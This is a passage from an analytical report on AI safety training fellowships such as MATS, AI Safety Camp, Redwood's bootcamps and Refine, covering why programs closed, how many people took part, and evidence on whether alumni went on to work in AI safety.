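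Linsefors did not share Ellen's view that alignment was impossible, so the two had divided the camp's projects. Ellen took those that aimed to stop or restrict AI development. Linsefors took the rest, which were the majority, and accepted almost any with a reasonable plan and a clear idea of how it might help. She agreed that the average participant was less talented than at MATS and said this was intentional. She said that after MATS had taken the people and mentors it wanted, hundreds of others were still worth training, and dozens of less famous researchers were happy to lead them. A former participant added that the camp was probably about 50 times cheaper than MATS.

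The cost argument seems to me too important to settle by counting papers, since most of the camp's participants were beginners who worked part-time.

Because the camp was cheap, only a few participants had to benefit for a grant to make sense, though the low price doesn't prove that the camp was good value.

*Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising (FBB #2)*, by a former participant with no experience of grantmaking, adds two practical objections. Grantmakers found it hard to associate themselves with some of Ellen's public positions, so Ellen might do better to run the advocacy projects as a separate organisation. The stipends also seemed unnecessary to the former participant, who had received about $900 and thought the camp could have used the money better. When *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025) appealed for funds for the eleventh camp, Linsefors calculated that stipends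 would make up 76% of a fully funded budget.

AI Safety Camp survived. Donors funded a low-cost tenth edition in early 2025. For the eleventh, the camp planned to pay stipends only to people who said the money would help their work. Linsefors stepped back to become an adviser, and a new coordinator took over the technical projects. Garg still included the camp in a December 2026 survey of fellowship projects, so it has probably continued.

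### Redwood loses faith in interpretability

Redwood Research ran MLAB, its engineering bootcamp, twice in 2022, and REMIX, its interpretability program, once that winter. It does not seem to have published a reason for stopping either program. Before the second MLAB, the organisers said more were possible if people were interested.

The best evidence comes from *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, in which Buck Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt discuss causal scrubbing, the method REMIX participants used to test explanations. They recall that it gave Redwood a way to score explanations, and that the ones researchers had considered good got unimpressive scores. Greenblatt had meanwhile tried to work out how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He found many overlapping rules of thumb and no simple way to write them down.

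Shlegeris remembers becoming increasingly doubtful during REMIX's week-long holiday in December 2022 that interpretability was worth so much of Redwood's effort. Greenblatt recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. In 2023, soon after teaching interpretability to newcomers through REMIX, Redwood abandoned it for AI control. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all.

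This explains the end of REMIX well, but not the end of MLAB, which taught general engineering and had supplied Redwood with staff. Redwood may have needed fewer recruits. It had lost the FTX money, and about ten people had left by mid-2023, some of them in layoffs. The bootcamps also competed with research for the same people. Greenblatt came to Redwood to write exercises for MLAB and teach it, but Redwood soon moved him to research.

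Other people kept the format going without Redwood. ARENA had run six times by October 2025, while MLAB ran twice. Newcomers to interpretability could apply to MATS, where the subject was growing just as Redwood gave it up.

### Refine and the Center for AI Safety

Adam Shimi was unusually open about why Refine would not have a second cohort. In a retrospective that Conjecture published on 24 November 2022, he wrote that a program that really aimed to produce new research agendas would have taken more effort. Conjecture would have had to recruit well outside the usual circles, select more strictly for people who could cope with working alone, and start with exercises in finding flaws in existing ideas. He did not cite money as a reason, although FTX had filed for bankruptcy two weeks earlier.

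Shimi also thought that other programs had made Refine less necessary. When he planned it, people outside the United States had almost no in-person programs to attend, and hardly any program spent much time on conceptual research. MATS, PIBBSS and ARENA had since begun to fill these gaps. He gave the MATS organisers some of his material on how scientists learn from productive mistakes, and hoped that PIBBSS would reach the kinds of people he had missed.

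Third, he doubted the goal itself, because training people to find new approaches leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else. That might make sense for someone with no ideas of their own, but Shimi had a research team at Conjecture and a plan he wanted to pursue. He also believed most other organisers were better at training people than he was.

One researcher who discussed Refine with Shimi thought he had judged it too harshly, but pointed out that a much longer program would demand a lot of whoever ran it. Shimi's decision seems reasonable either way, since a second short cohort would probably have had the same trouble and he did not want to spend years on a long one.

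The Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars only in 2022, and its seven-month fellowship for academic philosophers, held in San Francisco in 2023, also appears to have had a single cohort. The center does not seem to have publicly explained why it didn't continue either program. Cost may have been a reason for ending ML Safety Scholars, since the graduates' stipends alone came to at least $252,000. The center later offered a free online course based on a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The course pays no stipends, so it can take many more students.

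### New hosts and new names

Some programs that seem to have disappeared are still running under different organizations. MATS outgrew the Stanford group that started it and became an independent charity, and AGI Safety Fundamentals passed from a local effective altruism group to BlueDot Impact.

The Cambridge summer fellowship began under the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). By 2023 it belonged to the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), a fiscally sponsored project of the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities. Fiscal sponsorship means that an established charity handles the money and legal duties of a project that isn't a charity itself. In its review of that summer's events, ERA gave no reason for the new name.

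ERA was the closest thing to a successor to FHI's summer fellowship. Its 24 fellows spent eight weeks on nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI, and the organisers told them that ERA had no official line on most questions. The fellows also visited Oxford, where they heard from several FHI researchers less than a year before FHI closed. Fellows complained that events were arranged at the last minute, and one rated them 9 out of 10 for quality but 2 for organisation. ERA has since concentrated on AI.

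Student organisers in Berkeley started SPAR in 2023, and Kairos, a nonprofit founded the following year, took it over. A program that depends on students needs new organisers every year or two because they graduate. A permanent host can employ staff who remember the problems from earlier rounds.

### Which causes recur?

| Program | Years | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | 2015–2019 | None found in public | No direct successor; MATS later trained theorists |
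| AIRCS | 2018–2020 | MIRI ended the research it was hiring for; the pandemic | No direct successor |
| FHI Research Scholars Programme | 2018 to about 2023 | None specific; the faculty froze FHI's hiring | MATS Residency, for more experienced people |
| FHI Summer Research Fellowship | 2020 | None found in public | ERA |
| MLAB | 2022 | None found in public | ARENA and local bootcamps |
| REMIX | 2022–2023 | None found in public; Redwood had lost faith in interpretability | Interpretability streams at MATS |
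| Refine | 2022 | Too much effort; other programs; the organiser's own research | MATS and PIBBSS |
| ML Safety Scholars | 2022 | None found in public | A free online course |
| Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship | 2023 | None found in public | No direct successor |
| AI Safety Camp | Since 2018 | Nearly ended for lack of money | Continued on a smaller budget |
| SERI MATS | Since 2021 | Changed host | MATS, independent since 2024 |
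| CERI fellowship | Since 2021 or 2022 | Changed host and name | ERA |
| SPAR | Since 2023 | Changed host | Kairos |

The most common documented cause is a change in the host's research. It ended AIRCS, contributed to the end of Refine and very probably ended REMIX. The hosts, MIRI, Conjecture and Redwood, were research organisations that taught on the side, often with the same people. When their researchers had a better idea or lost confidence in an old one, the teaching stopped. MATS, ARENA and BlueDot, whose main business is training, can replace a mentor or rewrite a course when the research changes.

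Programs closed for lack of money less often than the collapse of FTX might suggest. No program in the table definitely closed for this reason, and AI Safety Camp kept running on volunteers and small donations. But organisations that only train people depend heavily on donors. MATS, for example, could not easily replace Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures if they stopped funding it.

Six of the nine programs that ended have no public explanation, and the pattern might look different if more hosts had said why their programs ended. An organisation has little to gain from publishing an explanation. Shimi's retrospective was useful to other organisers partly because Shimi admitted that Refine had missed its target.

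Anthropic and OpenAI have far more money than the organisations that ran AIRCS and MLAB, but running fellowships is not their main work either. Either company could end its program even with enough funds and applicants, because it wanted different people or no longer needed a fellowship to find them.

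## How many people have taken part?

Nobody keeps a complete count of the people who have gone through AI safety entry programs. Programs' published figures add up to about 260 places in mentored research in 2025, compared with about two dozen in 2018. Introductory courses have reached many more people, but most took only a few hours a week, so adding their numbers to those of full-time fellowships would be misleading.

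### Participants by year

A blank cell means there is no usable figure, not that nothing took place. MATS's winter cohorts appear under the year when most of the work happened.

| Year | Short workshops | Courses | Bootcamps | Mentored research and internships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI summer program: 14 | | | |
| 2017 | MIRI summer program: 20 places | | | |
| 2018 | MIRI summer program: 30 places; AIRCS: about 120 places | | | FHI scholars: 9; MIRI interns: 9; CHAI interns: at least 5; AI Safety Camp: at least 42 |
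| 2019 | MIRI summer program: 31; AIRCS: about 120 places | | | FHI scholars: 10; Centre for Effective Altruism: 11 |
| 2020 | | | | FHI summer fellowship: 27; CHAI interns: 8; AI Safety Camp: 32 |
| 2021 | | AGI Safety Fundamentals: 178 | | MATS pilot: 5 |
| 2022 | | BlueDot's alignment course: 342 offers; Harvard and MIT: about 130; ML Safety Scholars: just over 100 | MLAB, first run: 28 | MATS: 31; PIBBSS: 20; Refine: 5 |
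| 2023 | | | | MATS: 118; ERA: 24 |
| 2024 | | | | MATS: about 153; Pivotal: 15; AI Safety Camp: 130 |
| 2025 | | | | MATS: about 178; Anthropic: about 45; Pivotal: 38 |
| 2026 | | | ARENA, summer run: 26 finished | MATS, summer only: 120 planned; Anthropic: about 150 |

The last column totals about 700 places by the end of 2025, excluding AI Safety Camp, which has mostly been part-time. MATS provided roughly two thirds of them. The three courses admitted about ten times as many people as the three mentored programs in 2022, the only year with good figures for both.

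The Anthropic numbers are estimates, based on the places it planned for its two 2025 cohorts and its later total of more than 200 participants. At least 150 of those participants probably started in 2026, which would be more than MATS had ever taken in a single cohort.

### MATS, cohort by cohort

MATS has the longest run of comparable figures:

| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
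| Winter 2021–22 (pilot) | | 5 | 1 |
| Summer 2022 | | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2022–23 | | 58 | 17 |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | 40 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | about 80 | |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | | |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 planned | 100 planned |
| Autumn 2026 | | | |

MATS grew in two bursts. According to its *Winter 2023*, the cohort after the first full-scale one had 58 fellows, almost twice as many as the previous cohort. The next two cohorts were hardly any larger, and money was short in both. The summer 2024 cohort was larger, with about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, according to *Rauno Arike*, MATS's profile of a former fellow.

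The figure for winter 2024–25 is less certain. MATS expected to accept 80 people, and in March 2025 MATS (2025) told a mailing list that its last two programs had supported about 80 to 90 scholars, presumably in each program. MATS's *Winter 2026* and *Autumn 2026* don't give the number of fellows who took part. While raising money, Kidd had planned to expand the summer and winter programs of 2026 to 120 people each, but this plan doesn't show how many actually took part.

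### A growth rate of 24% a year

MIRI had 14 people at its summer program in 2016, and MATS planned for 120 in the summer of 2026. That is an 8.6-fold increase in ten years. The equivalent steady annual rate is

(120 / 14)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.24

or about 24% a year. Using MATS's 126 offers instead of the planned 120 fellows raises it only to 25%.

The growth rate depends more on the starting point. MIRI deliberately kept its 2016 program small, and starting from its 31 fellows in 2019 instead gives growth of 21% a year. Either rate also implies steady growth through 2020, although MIRI's program had stopped by then and MATS didn't exist yet.

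A more serious problem is that MIRI's program lasted 16 days, while a MATS fellow spends 12 weeks on research. Multiplying people by days gives 224 participant-days in 2016 and 10,080 in 2026, a 45-fold increase, or 46% a year. A day at one program may not be worth the same as a day at the other, but a simple head count leaves out the difference in length altogether.

Comparing only summer cohorts also understates growth when a program adds cohorts in other seasons. MATS's summer cohort grew from 31 people in 2022 to 98 in 2025, or 47% a year. Over the same period MATS added a winter cohort, so its places per calendar year rose from 31 to about 178, or 79% a year. It added an autumn cohort in 2026.

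The rate also does not reflect the growing number of programs. In 2025 Anthropic and Pivotal together provided about 83 places that had no equivalent in 2016. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of FHI, runs two more fellowships a year. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), each gives people new to AI governance three months for a research project.

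The 24% figure is calculated correctly, but I would not use it to describe how fast the programs grew. The growth in MATS's yearly places is a better guide to recent years, although it starts from a very small number.

### Why the totals disagree

MATS's cohorts from the pilot to summer 2025 add up to about 485 places, but MATS counted 446 fellows in its call for summer 2026, and Kidd gave the same number of alumni. Part of the difference is that some people took part more than once. One alumnus worked with John Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Nate Soares the following winter. Rounding may explain some of the rest, because the figures for two of the larger cohorts are approximate.

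In another announcement of the same summer program, MATS says it had supported over 500 researchers. It also reports more papers and citations there, so it probably wrote this announcement a little later and may have counted the winter 2026 cohort. That cohort would add about 100 people to the 446, taking the total past 500.

MATS may not always have removed repeat participants from its totals. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programs and received 72 responses, which it said was 46% of those alumni. That implies between 155 and 158 alumni, but the four cohorts had 154 places in total, and the number of alumni should be lower than that if repeat participants were counted once. Either the pilot was larger than the five people Kidd remembered, or MATS was counting places rather than people.

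Counting extension participants separately can also count people twice. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 people who stayed on after the main program. Adding them to the winter cohort of 63 would give 99 participants, 57% more than the actual number.

The problem is worse when totals are added across programs. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, attends ML4Good and then completes MATS would count three times. Organisers hope people will move between programs this way, and the more people do, the more the combined total overstates the number of participants.

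Some figures also include people who never took part. BlueDot's figure for 2022 is the number of offers it made. For MATS in summer 2026, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* similarly lists 126 offers and 63 people on a waiting list, some of whom may have replaced people who declined.

Dropouts affect courses most. ML Safety Scholars, for example, lost about 40% of its students. Losses seem smaller in mentored research, though nine people left MATS between the training and research phases in summer 2023. Whether to count those nine as participants depends on what the figure is for, since they used some of the mentors' time but didn't complete a research project at MATS.

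A few programs in the table, such as FHI's 2020 summer fellowship and ERA's in 2023, also covered topics other than AI, so their counts slightly overstate participation in AI safety.

Missing records have the opposite effect. MIRI's first summer program has no firm attendance figure, and the AIRCS numbers are estimates based on a typical workshop of 15 people. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, but a project can take more than one person, so the list doesn't show how many people took part. The table also has no figures for LASR Labs or Astra, and only one year each for ERA and PIBBSS.

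For mentored research, the people missing from these counts probably outnumber the repeat entries. Counting each participant once seems to reduce MATS's total by less than a tenth, while the missing programs have run for several years with perhaps dozens of people in each. More than 700 people had therefore probably done mentored research by the end of 2025. It is impossible to give even a likely minimum for courses, because many university groups ran their own versions.

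### Applications grew faster than places

MIRI had just under six applicants per place for its 2018 summer program. MATS had about eight in summer 2023, 13 in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 18 in 2026. Most of the recent figures come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an analysis of MATS's selection process.

Summer applications to MATS rose from 461 to 2,203 in three years, an average increase of 68% a year. The number of fellows doubled over the same period, or 26% a year. Summers should be compared with summers because winter cohorts receive fewer applications. The selection analysis describes the summer 2026 pool as about twice the size of the winter 2024–25 pool. It was two and a half times as large, but only 87% larger than the summer 2024 pool.

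Applications can grow faster than the number of interested people, because some people apply to several programs at once or reapply after a rejection. Starting a MATS application had also become easier by 2026, because applicants no longer had to begin by answering a particular mentor's difficult questions.

There is little sign that the extra applicants had weaker credentials. The share at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026. It then appears to fall to 8% in summer 2026, but the four education categories add up to only 75% for that cohort, compared with nearly 100% before. MATS probably recorded education differently or had missing answers, so the fall may not be real.

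Mentors wanted more people too. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 scholars, when it expected to accept 80. Not all of those mentors would have been suitable, but the other 143 places would have cost about $5.8 million at Kidd's later estimate of $40,800 for each additional fellow. That is nearly as much as all the cash donations MATS received in 2024. The number of participants partly reflects what funders would pay for, and is a weaker measure of how many people wanted to take part.

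### How large is the field?

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent study, estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as governance, policy and advocacy. The corresponding estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The MATS organisers' estimate of about 500 technical researchers in early 2024 falls between the two technical figures.

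McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on safety. The technical list's printed total is 645, but its entries add up to 629. Removing three organisations that had closed or left technical research gives 604, which McAleese rounds to 600. The non-technical list adds up to 489, compared with 500 in the text. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about each organisation's staff count.

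Readers pointed out larger problems. A researcher at CHAI said that the list counted 10 people there when about 18 would be closer, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation known for it. Chinese research groups were also largely missing. The list may have counted too many people elsewhere. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that only perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the governance of very powerful AI. McAleese agreed that the method counts people at AI safety organisations and uses them as a proxy for the field. On balance, the estimate of 1,100 is probably too low.

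The growth rate is less reliable than the size. An increase from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year, while a curve that McAleese fitted to technical staff numbers since 2010 gives 21%. The fivefold increase in non-technical work looks too fast to be entirely real, since a wider search in 2025 could have found organisations that the first one missed. But there was certainly rapid growth, as the number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period.

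About 40% of the technical jobs in 2025 were at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Members of MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort started two of these organisations, Apollo Research and Timaeus. The number of jobs therefore depends partly on the number of participants. The estimate also includes people who run entry programs. MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI account for 48 of the 604 technical staff, or 8%.

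### More trainees than new jobs?

| Measure | Period | Change | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS places per year | 2022–2025 | 31 to about 178 | 79% |
| MATS summer applications | 2023–2026 | 461 to 2,203 | 68% |
| All AI safety jobs | 2022–2025 | 400 to 1,100 | 40% |
| Technical AI safety jobs | 2022–2025 | 300 to 600 | 26% |

Participants and applications both grew faster than jobs, but the percentages aren't directly comparable. MATS's figure is the number of people who start in a year, while McAleese's is the number employed at one time. Even if MATS had stopped growing in 2023, it would still have produced new candidates every year.

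More people probably finished technical programs than there were new technical jobs for them. From 2023 to 2025, the mentored programs in the table had about 570 places, 449 of them at MATS, and most of the places were in technical research. McAleese estimates that the field gained about 300 technical jobs and 400 others between 2022 and 2025.

The gap is smaller than it looks because employers also had to replace people who left, some fellows returned to a doctorate or an existing job, and the estimate misses many posts in universities and at companies. But the programs missing from the table also trained people, as did ordinary PhD programs.

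McAleese's estimate ends in September 2025, before the programs' largest expansion. In 2026 MATS added its third cohort and Anthropic took on about 150 fellows. Those two changes alone would have brought in more people in a year than the roughly 100 technical jobs the field had been adding each year. Unless hiring also sped up, those jobs have probably become harder to get.

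## Did the programs lead people into AI safety work?

Most former participants whose careers have been traced were working on AI safety afterwards. MATS reports that this is true of about 80% of its alumni, and an independent count across nine fellowships found roughly the same share. It is much less clear how many of these people would have done so without a program.

### The MATS survey of 2024

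In September 2024, MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four cohorts. Of the 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. These two groups make up the 78% that MATS reported.

The response rate of 46% leaves a lot of room for error, because about 85 of the roughly 157 alumni did not answer. The lowest possible share assumes that none of those 85 worked on alignment, and the highest assumes that all of them did:

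lowest = 56 / 157 ≈ 36%

highest = (56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90%

| Kind of work | Respondents | Lowest share of all alumni | Highest share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alignment work | 56 of 72 (78%) | 36% | 90% |
| Working or interning, excluding independent research | 35 of 72 (49%) | 22% | 76% |

The true share was probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form about it.

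The second row matters because independent research often depends on short grants. One respondent had spent years applying for AI safety jobs that fitted their circumstances, and found living on such grants too stressful. Just over half of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for at least one job since the program. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

Outcomes were similar for the people who stayed on for the spring 2024 extension. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. That figure probably combines the 33% doing independent research, the 22% taking a PhD and the only 6% at technical safety organisations, since the three add up to exactly 61%. Another 17% had not found work by December 2024. Most scholars had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone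 who had planned to do so and succeeded.

### Later counts

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, from a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows it had supported by about then. Respondents came from every period of the program, but especially the recent cohorts. The analyst who summarised the answers warned that they came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and treated the results as an upper bound.

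Even as an upper bound, the employment figures are hard to use, because the columns probably don't measure what their headings suggest. The summary covers 106 of the respondents. Adding up its cohorts gives about 101 people at AI safety organisations and about 86 at leading AI companies, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. A few might be, if the analyst counted a company's safety team as a safety organisation, but the written conclusions give a much lower range for safety organisations, of 50% to 80% or more.

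The answers about how MATS had helped are more believable. The most common, given by 32 people, was better research or technical skills. Thirty mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These three help someone get hired without making them a better researcher.

In its call for summer 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded an organisation, but it did not explain how it arrived at these numbers. MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each former participant worked, mostly from public information, so the numbers may not come from a survey. Looking people up would avoid the problem of people who don't reply, but someone would still have to decide which jobs count as AI safety or security.

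In an independent count, a researcher collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in MATS, ERA, Pivotal, PIBBSS, the GovAI fellowships or one of four other programs. He found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. However, he extracted the data with AI tools and had no formal definition of a safety job, and he described his method as eyeballing and the result as directional.

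He also estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni, because many people don't list a fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have moved to another field have less reason to list one. If the profiles covered half of the alumni and none of the others had stayed in AI safety, the true share would be 40%. That is as unlikely as the 36% for MATS, but the two estimates of 80% are weaker evidence because both may miss people who left the field.

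His figures on repeat participation need less judgement, since a fellowship is either on someone's profile or not. They show that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, 12.4% before the one he was studying and 11.1% after it (a few had done both). The order differed between programs:

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
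| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA seems to have prepared people for other fellowships, while MATS was more often the last fellowship they did. The researcher thought it inefficient that one in nine people needed another fellowship after a program that was supposed to lead to a job. Some readers disagreed, because changing careers might take one person three months and another six, and undergraduates often do several internships. It would be more worrying if people were taking second fellowships mainly for the income, but the profiles can't show whether they were.

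### What would have happened otherwise?

The counterfactual impact of a program is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For one person, it can be written as

impact = outcome with the program − outcome without it

No one can observe what participants would have done without a program. If 80% of them went on to work in AI safety, the program could have changed nearly everyone's career or hardly anyone's. Selective programs choose people with experience, good references and a strong interest in the subject, who are the most likely to have succeeded anyway.

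Participants can be asked to guess what they would have done without a program. When Rocket and colleagues asked MATS scholars this about the winter of 2023–24, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% mentioned independent alignment research with a mentor, and 21% mentioned a technology company outside alignment. Scholars could give several answers, so at most 37% expected that they would have been doing alignment research that winter. This suggests that MATS brought forward at least some people's research, but those who would have been at a technology company might still have moved into safety a year later.

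In the alumni survey, about 78% of respondents also told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines both answers, and "possibly" can mean only a small chance. Only 10% thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. A few alumni mentioned drawbacks, including a strained relationship with a PhD supervisor and less time for learning to program. One felt afterward that they had no place in the field.

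Founders make stronger claims. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, has said that Apollo almost certainly would not have existed without MATS. He may be wrong about what would have happened otherwise, but he knows the circumstances well. An organisation that employs dozens of people can matter more than a small change in everyone else's prospects, and an average over all alumni would hide its effect.

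In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without offering a list. A quarter named a university group, and 20% named 80,000 Hours. About 2% named SERI MATS, about 2% named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and about 2% named either of Redwood's two bootcamps. These figures suggest that many people had decided what they cared about before they applied to any research program. They don't show that the programs failed, because the programs were young and small and the survey covered risks other than AI.

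### Comparing people on either side of the line

A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative. The last applicant a mentor accepts and the first one they reject are probably similar in ability and motivation. If those who were narrowly accepted are doing much more safety work two years later than those who were narrowly rejected, the program is a likely cause.

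MATS now has much of the data for this. In summer 2026 its streams ranked the applicants they wanted, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. As an illustration, suppose that two years later 80% of 60 narrowly accepted people work in AI safety, compared with 60% of 60 narrowly rejected ones. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way:

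1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 60) ≈ 0.16

The real effect could therefore be between 4 and 36 points. Combining four cohorts of the same size would halve the margin of error. MATS would also have to follow up the people it rejected, either by emailing them, though they have little reason to answer, or by looking for them online.

Some waiting-list applicants get in, so the analyst would have to compare people by their original ranking or adjust for late offers. Many of the others join Astra, LASR Labs or another fellowship. The comparison would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next best option, which is useful to MATS but understates the programs' combined effect.

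A shortage of jobs would bias the result in the opposite direction. If MATS helps a fellow get a job that would otherwise have gone to a rejected applicant, the comparison counts a success for the fellow and a failure for the applicant, but the field has the same number of researchers as it would have had without MATS. The employer may have hired a better researcher, but a count of jobs doesn't measure that.

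The method would also reveal little about the best fellows, because they are far above the admission cutoff. MATS has long expected a few exceptional people to account for most of its value. But applicants near the cutoff are the right people to study when deciding cohort size, because they are the ones a larger or smaller cohort would affect.

*Impact Analyst* (2026), a September job advertisement from MATS, calls MATS's understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be", although MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year. The analyst is supposed to estimate the value of one more fellow or mentor, and to judge results by counterfactual impact instead of the number of successful alumni. ARENA's unpublished look at its borderline applicants is the closest thing so far to a counterfactual comparison. BlueDot's evaluation of its 2022 course relied on staff judging which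 careers the course had changed.

### From too few mentors to too few jobs

In 2022, MATS planned its program around the limited time of a few mentors. Jobs in the field soon proved scarce too. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written when MATS was still called SERI MATS, describes a hiring round in which far more candidates met a reasonable standard than the organisation could hire. It accepts that joining an existing organisation and learning from experienced colleagues is normally wiser than founding one, but argues that existing organisations were turning away too many good people.

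Kidd had already heard the complaint that there were not enough jobs for everyone MATS trained. He replied in 2023, in part, that some alumni's projects were attracting funding and hiring others. MATS then began to study employers' needs more formally. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people, because the field had become too large for a few people to follow by intuition.

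MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. An organisation with money for another researcher might have nobody with time to train one, so it hired only people who could work almost alone. Employers relied heavily on references from people they trusted, because a bad hire would also use up senior staff's limited time.

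So experienced researchers were still the limit, but now as managers rather than mentors. MATS had plenty of willing mentors, and according to Kidd it accepted only 27% of the mentor candidates for winter 2026. But a mentor gives a fellow only an hour or two a week for a few months, while a manager has to support an employee for years. FHI's organisers had noticed something similar in 2020, when they easily found volunteers for an hour a week.

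Some of the employers wanted longer programs, because three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would sacrifice the research but let them see four or five times as many people. The employers also asked for standard written evaluations from mentors, covering qualities such as judgement, speed and independence.

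MATS sorts researchers into types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established line of research, while Connectors come up with new lines of research. Amplifiers manage people and projects so that others get more done. In late 2025, technical employers still mainly wanted Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. These employers also found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools than juniors, who tended to accept badly designed code. A program that trains people for current vacancies may therefore be preparing them for work that AI will soon do.

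These were impressions from 23 conversations, and few of the interviewees worked in governance. MATS had not systematically checked how accurate the predictions from its 2024 interviews were.

### The case for more founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that more people should found organisations and that those who do should get more status and money. He estimated in November 2025 that applications to MATS were growing by 50% a year from mentors and even faster from fellows, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. At those rates, mentor applications would grow about fivefold in four years and the number of working researchers only about 2.4-fold. Kidd runs an organisation himself and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

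Commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders* mostly wanted more good founders but doubted that encouraging juniors would produce them. Founders constantly have to decide which work matters, with no manager to ask. An ordinary business eventually learns from its customers whether its product is any good, but a safety nonprofit gets most of its feedback from funders and AI companies, who may share its mistaken beliefs. One commenter thought Kidd's practical advice would lead to a fifth organisation testing models, when it would be more useful to find a problem everyone else had neglected.

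Someone else asked whether Apollo had anyone very experienced when it started. The question is fair because Apollo is one of the successes MATS cites most often.

### Too many researchers?

Founders are only one of the groups that research fellowships don't set out to train. Kairos, which runs SPAR, and Constellation argued in spring 2026 that the field had become much better at producing researchers than people who could run things. They counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected that year, and roughly seven programs for everyone else, with about 300 participants. The figure for research fellows is far higher than the number of full-time places that MATS and Anthropic offered, presumably because it includes part-time programs such as SPAR, which admitted about 300 people in a single round.

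Employers reported that a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. A vacancy for a program manager or chief of staff might attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five met the basic requirements. Organisations could hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but people who could run a fellowship were harder to find because they needed to know which research and which people were promising.

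AI policy lacked experienced candidates more than it lacked programs. There are perhaps 15 to 20 fellowships in AI policy and governance, but the employers MATS interviewed said many technically strong candidates did not know how governments worked, including which agencies existed and how a legislature differed from a ministry. They recommended placing fellows in government offices or think tanks, where they could learn things that nobody writes down.

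An earlier critic of the research programs argued more broadly that if a research fellowship is the usual way to show commitment, future managers and campaigners first have to compete as researchers. In this critic's view, someone who narrowly fails at that might have been outstanding in government, and employers may prefer a former MATS fellow to an experienced business manager even for a management job.

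One person with long hiring experience replied that this preference was often right, because a technical person can learn to manage a team, but a manager without technical knowledge may never learn enough to set its priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the British civil service agreed, having once tried to teach technical skills to non-technical staff, who all dropped out. The critic said the first reply had changed his mind. That reply is a good argument for hiring researchers to manage researchers, but it doesn't apply as well to lobbying, communications or running events.

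Others pointed out that organisations hesitate to train beginners for operations because a badly handled contract or payroll can harm everyone, while a weak research project usually wastes only the mentor's time. That makes a protected training program more useful, provided the hosts don't depend on the trainees' first projects.

Kairos and Constellation planned the Generator Residency for 15 to 30 people from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents spent the first weeks developing their own proposals and then carried them out with a budget and an adviser. The organisers suggested projects such as running a specialist conference or building a hiring process for small organisations. One resident made an interactive map of the talent pipeline and where people drop out of it. The organisers hope that most residents looking for work will find a full-time job within a year, so the results are not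 due until the summer of 2027.

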